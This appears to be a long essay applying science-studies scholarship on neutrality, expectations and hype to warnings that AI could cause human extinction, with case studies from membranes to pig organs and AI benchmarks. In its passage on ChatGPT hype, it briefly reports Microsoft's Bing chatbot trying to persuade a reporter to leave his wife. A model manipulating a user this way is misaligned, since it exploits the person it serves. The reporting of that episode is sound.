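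The political theorist Langdon Winner reviewed the book for the New York Times under the headline "Pollution as Delusion". Critics complained that it treated the border more harshly than the centre, and that worry about pollution had spread far beyond small egalitarian groups. The theory also cannot establish whether a substance is toxic. Buried chemicals harm the families who live above them however those families organise themselves. Douglas later insisted that she had never doubted the dangers were real and had only asked how people choose among them. Wildavsky's last book, *But Is It True?* (1995), reviewed the evidence for a series of environmental scares. He judged many of them exaggerated, but to argue this he needed toxicology and atmospheric science, which the theory of sects could not supply.

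A similar account of AI safety would be easy to write, because many of the people most worried about extinction belong to small, close communities with a strong sense of mission. That might help explain why they dwell on extinction rather than biased hiring software. It would not explain the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement, because they run large companies at the centre of the market, where Douglas and Wildavsky's theory predicts complacency.

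### Captives of controversy

An analyst who treats both sides alike may still end up on one of them. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) describe how this happened to each of them in Australia.

Pam Scott studied a government laboratory for animal diseases in Australia. In 1981, farmers learned that CSIRO, the national research agency, had permission to bring live foot-and-mouth virus into the laboratory. An outbreak would have closed Australia's export markets for meat. Scott had no stake in the outcome and wanted to document how officials had reached the decision. CSIRO opened its files on condition that she clear her writing with the agency, then constantly challenged her interpretations. One supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up". Opponents passed her papers around and invited her to address farmers' groups.

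Brian Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. He drank fluoridated water before, during and after the research. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and 36 replied, with supporters and opponents of fluoridation replying at about the same rate. But only opponents sent him many articles and contacts. When he later sought comments on a book manuscript, all three opponents he approached commented, compared with 4 of 12 supporters.

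Evelleen Richards compared how doctors had evaluated vitamin C as a cancer treatment with how they had evaluated two other drugs: 5-fluorouracil, which was conventional but disputed, and interferon, which was then at the height of its hype as a wonder drug. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron promoted vitamin C, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic had found no benefit. Charles Moertel, who led the opposition at the clinic, praised Richards's analysis of the case for vitamin C but condemned her matching analysis of orthodox cancer research as a diatribe. Pauling and Cameron let her work in their files for several months. She eventually submitted objections to a draft report of the US Office of Technology Assessment because it left out Pauling and Cameron's criticisms of the trials.

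Scott and colleagues conclude that a symmetrical analysis is "almost always more useful" to the side with less scientific credibility. Equal treatment raises the standing of people whom experts usually dismiss, and threatens people who are used to deference. One side then helps the researcher and the other withdraws, which changes the evidence she can collect. Richards noticed that the change in evidence need not favour the side that helps. Pauling's private letters exposed his motives, while his opponents' letters stayed in closed files. A researcher studying AI could face the same imbalance if safety advocates argue about their motives on public forums while companies keep their deliberations private.

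Three accounts by colleagues of their own experience are a small sample, and in all three the outsiders had less scientific authority. In *Captivity and Commitment*, Martin (1998) added further cases and clarified that the prediction concerns scientific authority, not money or political power. Malcolm Ashmore, a sociologist of science, had imagined dying smokers suing a tobacco company, where a symmetrical analysis might help the richer side. Martin replied that the prediction implied this result, because tobacco companies have less scientific authority than the doctors who testify against them.

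Martin's own work on nuclear winter is closer to the AI dispute. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would chill the planet. The scientists who warned of it had more scientific authority than their critics but less political power, since the critics included the US Department of Defense. A prominent critic welcomed Martin's drafts, but more than one proponent was hostile to them.

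Predicting whom a symmetrical study of AI extinction warnings would help requires knowing which side has less scientific credibility, and the sides dispute that too. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers tend to dismiss the danger as speculative, and that they moved away from it at the 2025 summit in Paris. Yet Hinton and Bengio, the most cited computer scientists, take it seriously. Reactions to the study would also be informative, because a group that resents being treated as its opponents' equal probably considers itself the scientific mainstream.

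### Collins's defence of neutrality

Harry Collins had been through something similar, when parapsychologists used a study he wrote with Trevor Pinch to support their cause. In *Captives and victims*, Collins (1991) accepts almost all of the description but denies that it makes trying to be neutral pointless. He treats neutrality as a rule about how to do research, separate from the effects of that research. A physicist may leave a weapons project because she fears the bomb, without thinking that her fear affected her measurements. Collins also points out that a researcher can answer a charge of bias by showing how she worked, but has no defence against how others use her results. His political argument is that governments like to call sociologists subversive when they report that poverty is worse than it looks, and that sociologists who accept the label weaken their own findings.

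The reply from Martin, Richards and Scott, which the journal printed with Collins's comment, raises three difficulties. A symmetrical approach affects who will talk to the researcher. A researcher who knows that symmetry usually helps the less credible side cannot choose it neutrally. Funding and careers also influence which methods researchers use.

Collins could accept that access is a difficulty, since a researcher can report who refused to talk and allow for the gap. Funding also has an influence, but it affects committed research just as much. The argument about choosing a method is more serious, but it depends on treating a foreseen effect as an intended one. Judges, for example, apply the presumption of innocence knowing that it helps some guilty defendants, but not in order to help them.

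Collins's distinction also applies to extinction warnings. If parapsychologists' use of his study is not evidence against the study, then AI companies' use of the extinction argument is not evidence against the argument. A critic would have to show that the companies' interests affected how people reached or tested its premises.

### When the wrong people borrow the tools

Bruno Latour, Woolgar's co-author on a study of laboratory life, came to worry about who else was using their methods. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam*, Latour (2004) quotes a Republican strategist's advice to keep stressing "the lack of scientific certainty" about global warming. Latour had spent years drawing attention to the uncertainty behind scientific facts, and asked whether he had been foolish to do so. He saw a similarity between conspiracy theories and a crude kind of social criticism, since both start by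 disbelieving what people say and then explain it by powerful forces in the background.

His diagnosis resembles the charge of gerrymandering. Critics, he argues, put objects in one of two positions. In the "fairy position", the thing people believe in is only a screen onto which they project their wishes. In the "fact position", solid forces such as class or economics determine what people do without their knowing it. Critics put what they dislike in the first position and their favourite explanations in the second, and they always win because they never put the same object in both. Someone who calls superintelligence a fantasy of rich men and then explains the fantasy by the needs of capital is using both positions.

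Latour remained a constructivist. He wanted scholars to study "matters of concern" by tracing all the people, instruments and institutions that a fact depends on, so that readers would have more reason to take the fact seriously.

A similar worry arises in the AI debate. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen divided the people who warn about AI into "Baptists", who believe what they say, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from rules that keep out competitors. AI ethics critics make much the same point about executives, but Andreessen was defending companies' freedom to build AI as fast as they can.

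In *Post-Truth, Common Worlds and Critical Politics*, Giraud and Aghassi-Isfahani (2020) argue that when Latour tells critics to stop debunking, he lends support to people who want to dismiss feminist and anti-racist scholarship altogether. They think his 2004 essay presents his old approach as new and makes it attractive by caricaturing everyone else's. Their main concern is his later book *Down to Earth* (2018), which makes the climate the organising force in politics and so risks pushing racial and colonial inequality into the background.

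Giraud and Aghassi-Isfahani also doubt that restating facts is enough. During the 2016 US election, Hillary Clinton's campaign released medical information to stop rumours about her health. One website then described a routine blood thinner mentioned in it as "risky rat poison". They attribute the rumours' persistence partly to old prejudices about frail women, which critical scholars are well placed to expose. The episode supports their view that accurate information can fail to persuade. But the prejudice helps explain why people believed the rumours, and anyone who wanted to know whether Clinton was seriously ill still had to look at the medical evidence.

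### The case for open partisanship

Some STS scholars think that neutrality favours the powerful. Martin, Richards and Scott, in their exchange with Collins, observed that most intellectuals support the dominant ideology while claiming to be neutral, so attacking claims of neutrality may do more to unsettle power than repeating them. They suggested that openly committed scholarship and activism had often achieved more on war and poverty than studies that appeared detached, though they wanted someone to test this.

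In *Look Away*, Christensen (2019) makes a related complaint about sociologists who study campaigns over social problems. Campaigners with friends in the media or money for public relations are heard more easily, so researchers who follow the claims in circulation will focus on them and overlook the marginalised. Chief executives can get their views on AI into a Senate forum far more easily than a man the police have wrongly arrested, and a study that gave each claim space in proportion to its publicity would reproduce that imbalance.

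This is a good reason to study present harms and to seek out the people who suffer them. But it does not make extinction less likely, and people without power would die in it along with everyone else. Even Martin, whom colleagues took for an advocate of compulsory commitment, denied that he had told analysts to pick a side. He had asked for more scholars, though not all, to work on pressing problems such as war and repression.

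Analysts who declare their side also help readers, who can allow for a bias they know about. Scott and colleagues remark that a partisan is most effective when she looks neutral, because each side values support from someone who appears independent. By that reasoning, a declared opponent of the AI industry who calls extinction risk a narrative misleads fewer people than a supposedly detached analyst who does the same.

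## The sociology of expectations: how promises and warnings gather support

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect what people do before anyone can know whether the predictions will come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. Researchers leave the forecasting to others and ask who uses a forecast and what they gain by using it. Scholars who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone could therefore still agree on what the warnings have led people to do. Most of this research concerns promises, however, so it needs some adapting before it can be applied to warnings.

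### From promise to requirement

The Dutch STS scholar Harro van Lente worked out the basic sequence in the early 1990s.

1. Someone voices a promise, usually a vague one.
2. Others repeat it until a company, ministry or funding body puts it on the agenda.
3. Planners turn it into requirements, which specify what the technology must do and how well.
4. A funder pays for the work and shields the researchers for a while from demands for a finished product. In return they owe results that meet the requirements.

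Partial results then support a more specific promise, and the sequence starts again. Each round doesn't always narrow the gap between the promise and the technology.

The obligation appears at the third step. After that, a researcher whose idea fails has failed to deliver what she promised, as well as being wrong. People who never promised anything can also come under pressure. Once an industry believes a technology is coming, a firm that ignores it has to explain why. One of van Lente's examples was the race for high-definition television, in which Japan, Europe and the United States each feared falling behind.

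He and Arie Rip described the sequence on a larger scale in a 1998 paper on membrane technology. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and blocks others. Engineers used membranes to take salt out of seawater, hospitals used them to clean the blood of kidney patients, and dairies used them to concentrate whey. These were separate trades with their own problems. Then advocates began to describe "membrane technology" as a single field with a great future.

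Van Lente and Rip argue that people talked about membrane technology as a field before it was one in practice. Once officials and companies had accepted that it was promising, they could ask what their own country or laboratory was doing about it. A chemist who had worked on desalination now had a reason to call herself a membrane technologist. In the 1980s the Dutch government set up a membrane research programme, which needed goals, applicants and industrial partners. By looking for these, people built the field that advocates had been talking about.

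This could happen without anyone lying or exaggerating, so an analyst can trace the sequence without accusing anyone of bad faith. But the advocates needed more than talk, and they could point to dialysis, which was already keeping patients alive. A label for something that had never worked might have attracted a committee and then been forgotten.

### How people remember failed promises

Brown and Michael studied the failed promise of transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped that genetically modified pigs would provide organs that the human immune system would not immediately reject. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. About a decade later, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, who looked back on those hopes as naive. One recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone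 would get a pig heart at fifty. A regulator mentioned that the official committee still had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because its founders had expected whole organs and not, say, cells for treating the brain.

The interviewees agreed about the past but disagreed about what it implied for stem cells, the new hope of the time. A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do", unlike using human cells. A biotechnology researcher at the institute that had cloned Dolly the sheep thought stem cells would hit the "same brick walls", because scientists who need money are always under pressure to promise too much. The surgeon blamed the earlier disappointment on biology and could treat it as a special case, while the researcher blamed it on the pressure to win funding, which had not changed.

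People use the past in two ways when they argue about AI. A sceptic recalls that earlier AI booms ended in disappointment and expects this one to do the same. Someone who takes the extinction warnings seriously replies that the earlier systems lacked data and computing power. Brown and Michael's method shows how each side uses the past, but which side is right depends on the technical question of whether the old obstacles remain. Brown and Michael also warn against the circular argument of treating high hopes as proof that a technology is immature, then using its immaturity to explain the high hopes.

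In 2003 their own case, the transplanting of pig organs into people, seemed to be a promise that had failed. But in March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically modified pig kidney into a living patient, and in 2025 US regulators allowed a clinical trial to start. The promise now looks more like one made about thirty years too early, which is a reason to be careful with any lesson that depends on a technology having failed for good.

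### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. He had developed the idea of a certainty trough in an earlier book on nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who worked on guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into an accuracy figure and were fairly uncertain about it. Officials who relied on the missiles without building them were confident. People committed to a rival technology, such as bombers, doubted the missiles most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line starts high, dips into the trough for those one step removed, and rises again for outsiders.

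Brown and Michael found that the certainty trough had to be amended to fit the case of pig organ transplants, because scientists looking for investors sounded very certain. They explain that such a scientist has two roles. She has doubts as a researcher, but as an entrepreneur she uses her own research to raise money, which puts her in the trough with the other users. They add that the person who makes the promise may profit from a rising share price long before anyone can tell whether the promise was good, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the losses if it fails.

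Whether AI fits the trough depends on which claim people are certain about. If the claim is that developers can keep their systems under control, the trough implies that the builders will have doubts, the businesses that buy the systems will be confident, and hostile outsiders will doubt the claim most. An extinction warning signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio roughly fits this pattern, since it expresses insiders' doubts about the technology. But if the claim is that AI will soon be powerful enough to overthrow humanity, the researchers should be more hesitant than executives and investors. Distance from the research also cannot explain why Yann LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio.

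A warning also doesn't require much certainty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten is very unsure what will happen but still has a strong reason to sign the 2023 statement, so a signature is poor evidence that the signatory is certain of anything. By contrast, an entrepreneur who told investors that her product had a one in ten chance of working would need to promise an enormous return.

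Brown and Michael expected scientists to keep their doubts private and make their promises in public. The chief executives who signed are harder to classify because they publicly expressed doubt about the technology they sell. An analyst could test whether they were acting as researchers or as entrepreneurs by comparing what each of them told investors, legislators and colleagues in the same month.

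The trough also doesn't show whose judgment to trust. MacKenzie's diagram suggests that the people who produce knowledge are the best judges of it. Lahsen challenged this in a 2005 study of climate modelling, based on interviews and time spent among the modellers. The modellers were sometimes worse than the users of their models at noticing flaws. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer, because the models came from several places and many people both built and used them. Large AI systems raise the same difficulties. Nobody is close, in MacKenzie's sense, to a superintelligent machine, because nobody has built one. An engineer who knows today's models well may still have little idea how a very different successor would behave.

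### Feared futures

Sociologists of expectations wrote mostly about hope until Tutton (2011), in *Promising pessimism*, looked at the bad futures that companies describe. He read documents that three biotechnology firms, deCODE Genetics, DNAPrint Genomics and NitroMed, had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alongside hopeful projections, the firms listed the failures, disappointments and financial losses they might face. Tutton argued that scholars had paid too little attention to this pessimism and asked what they could learn from it about science as a business.

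Part of the explanation is legal. American law requires listed companies to disclose such risks, and it gives a firm some protection if a forecast made with proper caution turns out wrong. A warning can therefore make a promise safer to publish. This shows that a company can promote a technology and describe its dangers in the same document without contradicting itself. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies profit from extinction warnings, because the biotechnology firms were describing how they might fail, and mostly what their shareholders would lose, while an extinction warning describes what could happen to everyone if the engineers succeed.

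Fear can also support a promise directly. Supporters of biotechnology have described futures in which more people starve or die of disease unless the research goes ahead. An AI company uses a similar argument when it warns that AI is dangerous and concludes that careful people should be the ones to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of the same danger but concludes that nobody should build it for now. An analyst who records only that both spread fear will miss that they ask governments for opposite things.

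Van Lente's four steps fit a warning reasonably well. The 2023 statement warned of a danger and asked governments to make it a "global priority", a request for a place on the agenda. In October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. In November the British government founded an AI Safety Institute with public money. The order of events suggests that the warning influenced these policies but doesn't establish it, particularly as the executive order also dealt with fraud, discrimination and much else. A sociologist would look for drafts and minutes in which officials give the warnings as their reason.

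President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the ease with which he did so suggests that a warning needs more support than a promise does. A promise can gain support from partial results. A membrane that filters one litre of water is evidence that a bigger one might filter a thousand, and a firm already selling membranes will defend the programme. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look mistaken. Programmers spent years repairing software so that it would not misread dates from the year 2000 onwards, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. Those who warn about AI need some way to show progress against a catastrophe that has not occurred, such as tests that catch a model misbehaving.

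A warning also has to leave people something to do. If extinction were certain, nobody could have a duty to prevent it, which may be why the gloomiest forecasts still describe a way out. If the way out is to stop developing AI, people who would gain by continuing have to cooperate. A country that stops alone has not removed the danger, whereas the Dutch could fund membranes whether or not the Belgians joined in. A warning avoids this problem if the only remedy it proposes is more safety research. That remedy needs a funder and some willing researchers, and once it has them, the warning works much like a promise.

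Hope may also be hard to argue against. Brown and Michael cite the sociologist Michael Mulkay's study of British parliamentary debates on embryo research, in which hopeful visions of the future seemed almost impossible to attack. Parliament allowed the research in 1990. This is only one issue in one country, but it counts against the assumption that frightening people is the easy way to get what one wants.

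### What AI specialists said between 2017 and 2019

The fullest study of AI by this method is *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos 2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh. It combines historical documents with 25 interviews. The documents cover two earlier periods of excitement, 1960 to 1975 and 1980 to 1990, and the quieter years between them. The interviews, from 2017 to 2019, were with specialists in Britain who were developing AI.

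In the historical part, Galanos questions the usual story of "AI winters", the periods in the mid-1970s and early 1990s when investors lost confidence and funding fell. Work on particular applications continued through both, and the metaphor wrongly suggests that another winter must come. Galanos thinks that hype moves from one social group to another instead of dying away. Funders also changed the promise. Researchers had offered machines that think, but funders wanted industrial and military tools, so AI gradually became narrower than its founders had imagined. This resembles van Lente's third step, except that the requirements replaced much of the original promise.

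The specialists acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. They worried that hype would harm their work by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get money. Galanos distinguishes romantics, who want to advance AI as a science, from researchers who treat hype as an opportunity and fit their proposals to whatever governments are funding.

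Galanos observed that few AI specialists took part in the public debates that shaped opinion and policy, while influential people with no technical training in AI presented it either as the solution to everything or as a nightmare that would end humanity. This observation helped prompt the research, so the interviews did not test it independently. It was a fair description of figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, but there were exceptions even then. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, was one of Hawking's co-authors on a well-known 2014 newspaper article about the dangers of AI. Since Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, nobody can plausibly say that the alarm comes only from outsiders.

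The specialists Galanos interviewed had reason to play up the benefits of AI and to play down the danger, since public fear could hurt their funding. Their expertise was also in the systems of 2017 to 2019, which could do far less than today's. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how researchers in Britain handled expectations at that time, but weak evidence about whether the frightening expectations were right.

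### Choosing cases with hindsight

Galanos interviewed people while the outcome was still open, which is an advantage over most of this literature. Van Lente and Rip wrote about membranes after the field was established, and Brown and Michael asked about pig organs after the disappointment. Choosing cases after the outcome is known makes it difficult to say how much an expectation contributed to it. Other advocates must have proposed fields that never got a journal or a research programme, and without counting them nobody knows how often a promise like the one about membranes succeeds. People also tend to revise their memories of what they expected to fit what happened. A better design would be to list the promises and warnings made about several technologies in a given year, before anyone knows the results, and follow them all.

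Hindsight is especially limited for extinction warnings because no historian would survive one that came true. However large the risk was, every past warning that historians can study was false, or concerned a risk that people escaped or a danger still to come. A long record of human survival after such warnings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the risks were small. Historians can still check which forecasters were right about the smaller predictions that came with the warnings, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year.

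## Hype studies: warnings read as promotion

Hype is an inflated expectation. A critic who calls an extinction warning hype is saying that it makes AI look more powerful than it is, and that this helps someone sell AI. This is a stronger claim than saying that the warning attracts support, which any successful promise does.

### The hype cycle

The best-known account of hype is a chart that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995, in her first year as an analyst at Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on buying technology. On the chart, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations" after a breakthrough or a product launch, then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when the technology disappoints. They climb a "slope of enlightenment" as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner uses the curve to advise clients that bold companies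 may buy early but cautious ones should wait.

Arie Rip, van Lente's co-author on membranes, called the cycle a folk theory in 2006, meaning a pattern that people in a trade accept from experience and act on without it having been properly tested. Belsunces Gonçalves cites later researchers who found it inaccurate and too simple. The cycle would be hard to test because expectations have no unit of measurement, Gartner's analysts decide by discussion where each technology belongs, and a technology that never recovers could always be described as still in the trough.

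People can easily misread Gartner's hype curve. It follows buyers' hopes, so a technology's position in the trough is not evidence that it is weak or safe. Gartner's 2025 chart put generative AI in the trough, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that concerns had shifted from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and repaid their cost. Only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, and Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Yet the models improved enormously over the same period.

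### A new field and two meanings of "hype"

Hype studies grew out of the sociology of expectations. Belsunces told Tech Policy Press that it began with a double panel at an STS conference in 2024. The first Hype Studies Conference followed in Barcelona on 10–12 September 2025, with more than 400 registered participants and 80 presentations, according to Human-IST's *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025). In *Will the bubble burst?*, Michalec (2025) jokingly hoped that STS research on hype had not reached a peak of inflated expectations.

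Scholars define hype differently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the scholar Adriana Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". On this definition, anyone who calls a statement hype is making a claim about what AI can do. In *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues describe hype as a condition of modern technology, bound up with funding, legitimacy and power, and reject the idea that it is merely exaggeration. Pollock and Williams, two Edinburgh scholars of innovation, similarly suggest that hype has become a kind of infrastructure.

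In the broader sense, an accurate statement can be hype if it moves enough money and attention. The 2023 extinction statement may well be hype in this sense, whether or not it is true. A critic who shows only that a warning is hype in this sense is wrong to dismiss it as exaggerated. Michalec asks who has the authority to separate true claims from false ones, but does not answer the question. Critics who call extinction warnings exaggerated need an answer, because their charge depends on it.

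### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 post called *You're Doing It Wrong*. The post describes how criticism can promote the thing it attacks.

1. A firm claims that its product has great power, because the claim attracts customers and investors.
2. A critic believes the claim without checking it and objects that so much power is dangerous.
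3. People who would have discounted the firm's advertising now hear the same claim from an apparent opponent of the firm, and are more inclined to believe it.

Vinsel's targets included critics of social media. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors, meaning the overblown claim that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook can control minds repeats this sales pitch disapprovingly. It would be more useful for her to investigate whether the advertisements work. She might find that the company collects far too much data in order to sell mediocre advertising, which is a different problem with different remedies.

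Vice named biogenetics and AI alongside social media as subjects of criti-hype, and admitted that its own technology site was fond of the genre. Academics write it too. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that progressive scholars who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use and which has not yet hurt anyone. An AI ethicist who relies on the claims of a company selling chatbots to schools to warn that chatbots will replace every teacher is writing criti-hype, and so is anyone who relies on Sam Altman's claims to warn of extinction.

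The diagnosis fits only if the critic took the belief from the firm, which an analyst can trace historically. A columnist who first heard of superintelligence from OpenAI's publicity may meet this condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky does not, because he was warning of the danger before OpenAI existed. Nor do Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who know the technology from their own research.

The firm's claim must also be inflated. Suppose an arms company boasts that its missile can sink an aircraft carrier, and a peace campaigner objects that such a missile is dangerous. If the missile can't hit anything, she has helped the company sell a useless weapon. But if it works, she is right, even though the company welcomes the publicity. Someone has to test the missile to find out which is the case.

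### Bareis on the hyping of ChatGPT

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) is the most detailed study to treat extinction warnings as part of hype. Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg and a co-founder of the hype studies group, used three kinds of material from November 2022 to August 2024: archived versions of the websites of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat; public statements by 17 prominent figures, from Altman, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen to Hinton, Bengio and Nick Bostrom; and 86 New York Times articles, selected from several hundred search results. He interpreted the metaphors, motifs and stories in these texts and found four building blocks.

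1. Strategic ignorance: companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's early landing page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the system could not look anything up and often invented its answers.
2. The weird and eerie: journalists and users marvelled at disturbing behaviour. In February 2023 the Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
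3. The battle: the press described a fight among technology giants. Bareis found that the Times used this metaphor more than the executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.
4. Crossing the line of the normal: prominent people spoke of salvation or apocalypse. Bareis places two documents here, the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, and the extinction statement of that May.

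He shows that the statement spread. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted its phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech that September. He also observes that none of the companies paused.

Bareis's evidence is much weaker on whether the warnings promoted chatbots. ChatGPT had already gained 100 million users by February 2023, before either document appeared, so the fourth block cannot explain that growth. He acknowledges that he did not examine investment or stock prices. He also chose public figures for their influence and their stake in the technology, and his list includes both people who fear AI and Andreessen, who ridicules that fear. If both fear and ridicule feed the hype, signing the extinction statement does not set someone apart as a promoter.

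Bareis uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to explain what "hypers" are doing. He argues that they are indifferent to whether their statements are true, rather than lying. That is a claim about their state of mind, and public interviews and blog posts are poor evidence for it. Establishing it would take private messages, or a record of what a person did when being truthful went against their interests.

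A critic who follows Bareis's advice cannot show that an extinction warning meets his definition of hype. He defines hype as promoting a "commendable" development that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Human extinction is not commendable, so a warning can fit only by advertising the power of the AI behind it. The critic must also show that the predicted outcome is implausible. But Bareis advises critics not to argue about plausibility at all, because he thinks any engagement gives hypers more attention. He recommends ignoring them or challenging their standing to speak.

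When Bareis does judge plausibility, he argues from how language models work. In his view, they compute statistical relations between fragments of text and understand nothing, so it is unsurprising that they have trouble with historical facts and logic. This described the chatbots of 2022 fairly well, but as a claim about what such systems can ever do, it was a prediction that later models could prove wrong.

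### Deep hype

Ordinary hype can be checked within a few years, because the promised product either arrives or doesn't. In 2025 Belsunces coined the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because the timing is undefined, these promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present" and keep investors interested for much longer. His main example is AGI. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to 40 billion dollars, the largest private funding round for a technology start-up up to that point, with AGI research as an explicit aim, although there was no agreed definition of AGI.

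Belsunces argues that uncertainty helps the promoters, because a vague promise can appeal to many investors at once and survive many disappointments. He also describes what he calls sociotechnical fictions, stories about technologies that do not yet exist, which audiences take for fact because they come from scientists and engineers. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in statements by AI leaders. Four concern AGI itself (conceptual, application, temporal and value) and five concern its consequences. He treats them as a single network, although reducing each one would take something quite different.

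| Uncertainty | What is unsettled | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Agreement on a definition |
| Application | What AGI could do for people | Tests on particular tasks |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Checking dated forecasts as they fall due |
| Value | Whether it can earn a profit | Company accounts |
| Governance | Who should control it | Political decisions |
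| Economic | What happens to jobs and prices | Labour and price statistics |
| Geopolitical | Whether it would let one country dominate | Very little in advance |
| Existential | Whether it would rescue or destroy humanity | Tests of how AI systems behave, in part |
| Ethical | What sacrifices its benefits would justify | Moral argument |

Some of his examples are easy to verify. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had generated 100 billion dollars in profits, which is a strange measure of intelligence but can be checked. Other examples fit his description. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the technology could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, so no arrival date could refute him.

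If nobody can yet verify a promise, nobody can yet show that it is exaggerated either. Belsunces is inconsistent on this point. He describes the feasibility of AGI as an unresolved controversy, citing researchers who think that current methods cannot produce it and others who think that language models already have. But he later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". That claim needs a technical argument, which an analysis of speeches and funding rounds can't provide.

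He also wrongly places the open letter of March 2023 six days after Altman's Senate testimony, which took place that May. The error is small, but an account of how each statement contributed to the next depends on their order.

### Checking the diagnosis against test results

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly private. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved 13 percent, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a revised version.

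OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version, with their solutions. A student of hype would ask about this interest, and the question is useful because an analyst can check whether the model did better on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. The difference may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Astra's score is too high for it to have failed many problems in any large group.

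Measurement can also show that a claim is overstated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explained that the model scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions used for every company, and came close to perfect only with software adapted for the purpose. Knowing only that OpenAI profits from high scores would have given a reader good reason to suspect this claim, but not to dismiss the mathematics.

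The Tier 4 results contradict the claim in hype studies that language models are unsuited to logic. They also count against Belsunces's description of AGI hype as a dynamic that often delivers no tangible progress. One of the promises he quotes is OpenAI's statement that AGI could aid "in the discovery of new scientific knowledge". That promise looked too vague to verify in 2025, but a year later anyone could verify part of it, because Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

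Much of what AI companies promise can't be tested this way. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, and a system that excels at them may still be bad at running a hospital or judging a witness. The results don't show that AI will make goods cheap, cure diseases or repay its investors. They also can't show that AGI has arrived, since no one agrees on what it is.

Language models' great skill in mathematics makes it somewhat more plausible that people can build machines capable of taking over the world, although seizing power would also take planning, persuasion and control of physical resources. Mathematics scores are not evidence for or against the premise that such a machine may develop goals at odds with human welfare. Critics who called the warnings hype because language models cannot reason can no longer make that argument. They can still argue that engineers will find it easy to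 give machines acceptable goals, but that is a claim about alignment and doesn't depend on the study of hype.

Belsunces could reply that promoters will move on to a grander promise after each success. Some will, and the remedy is to ask them beforehand which results would count as failure. Critics who call a claim about AI exaggerated should likewise be able to name a result that would change their minds.

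### Critics who reject the hype frame

Some of the sharpest objections to talk of hype come from people who regard AI companies as a menace. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a false promise that an AI tool can do something or soon will, so calling something hype is at heart "a technical claim". They agree that false advertising deserves correction, but think that ending all hype would solve hardly any problems. One habit they consider inadequate is "declaring AI doomerism advertising".

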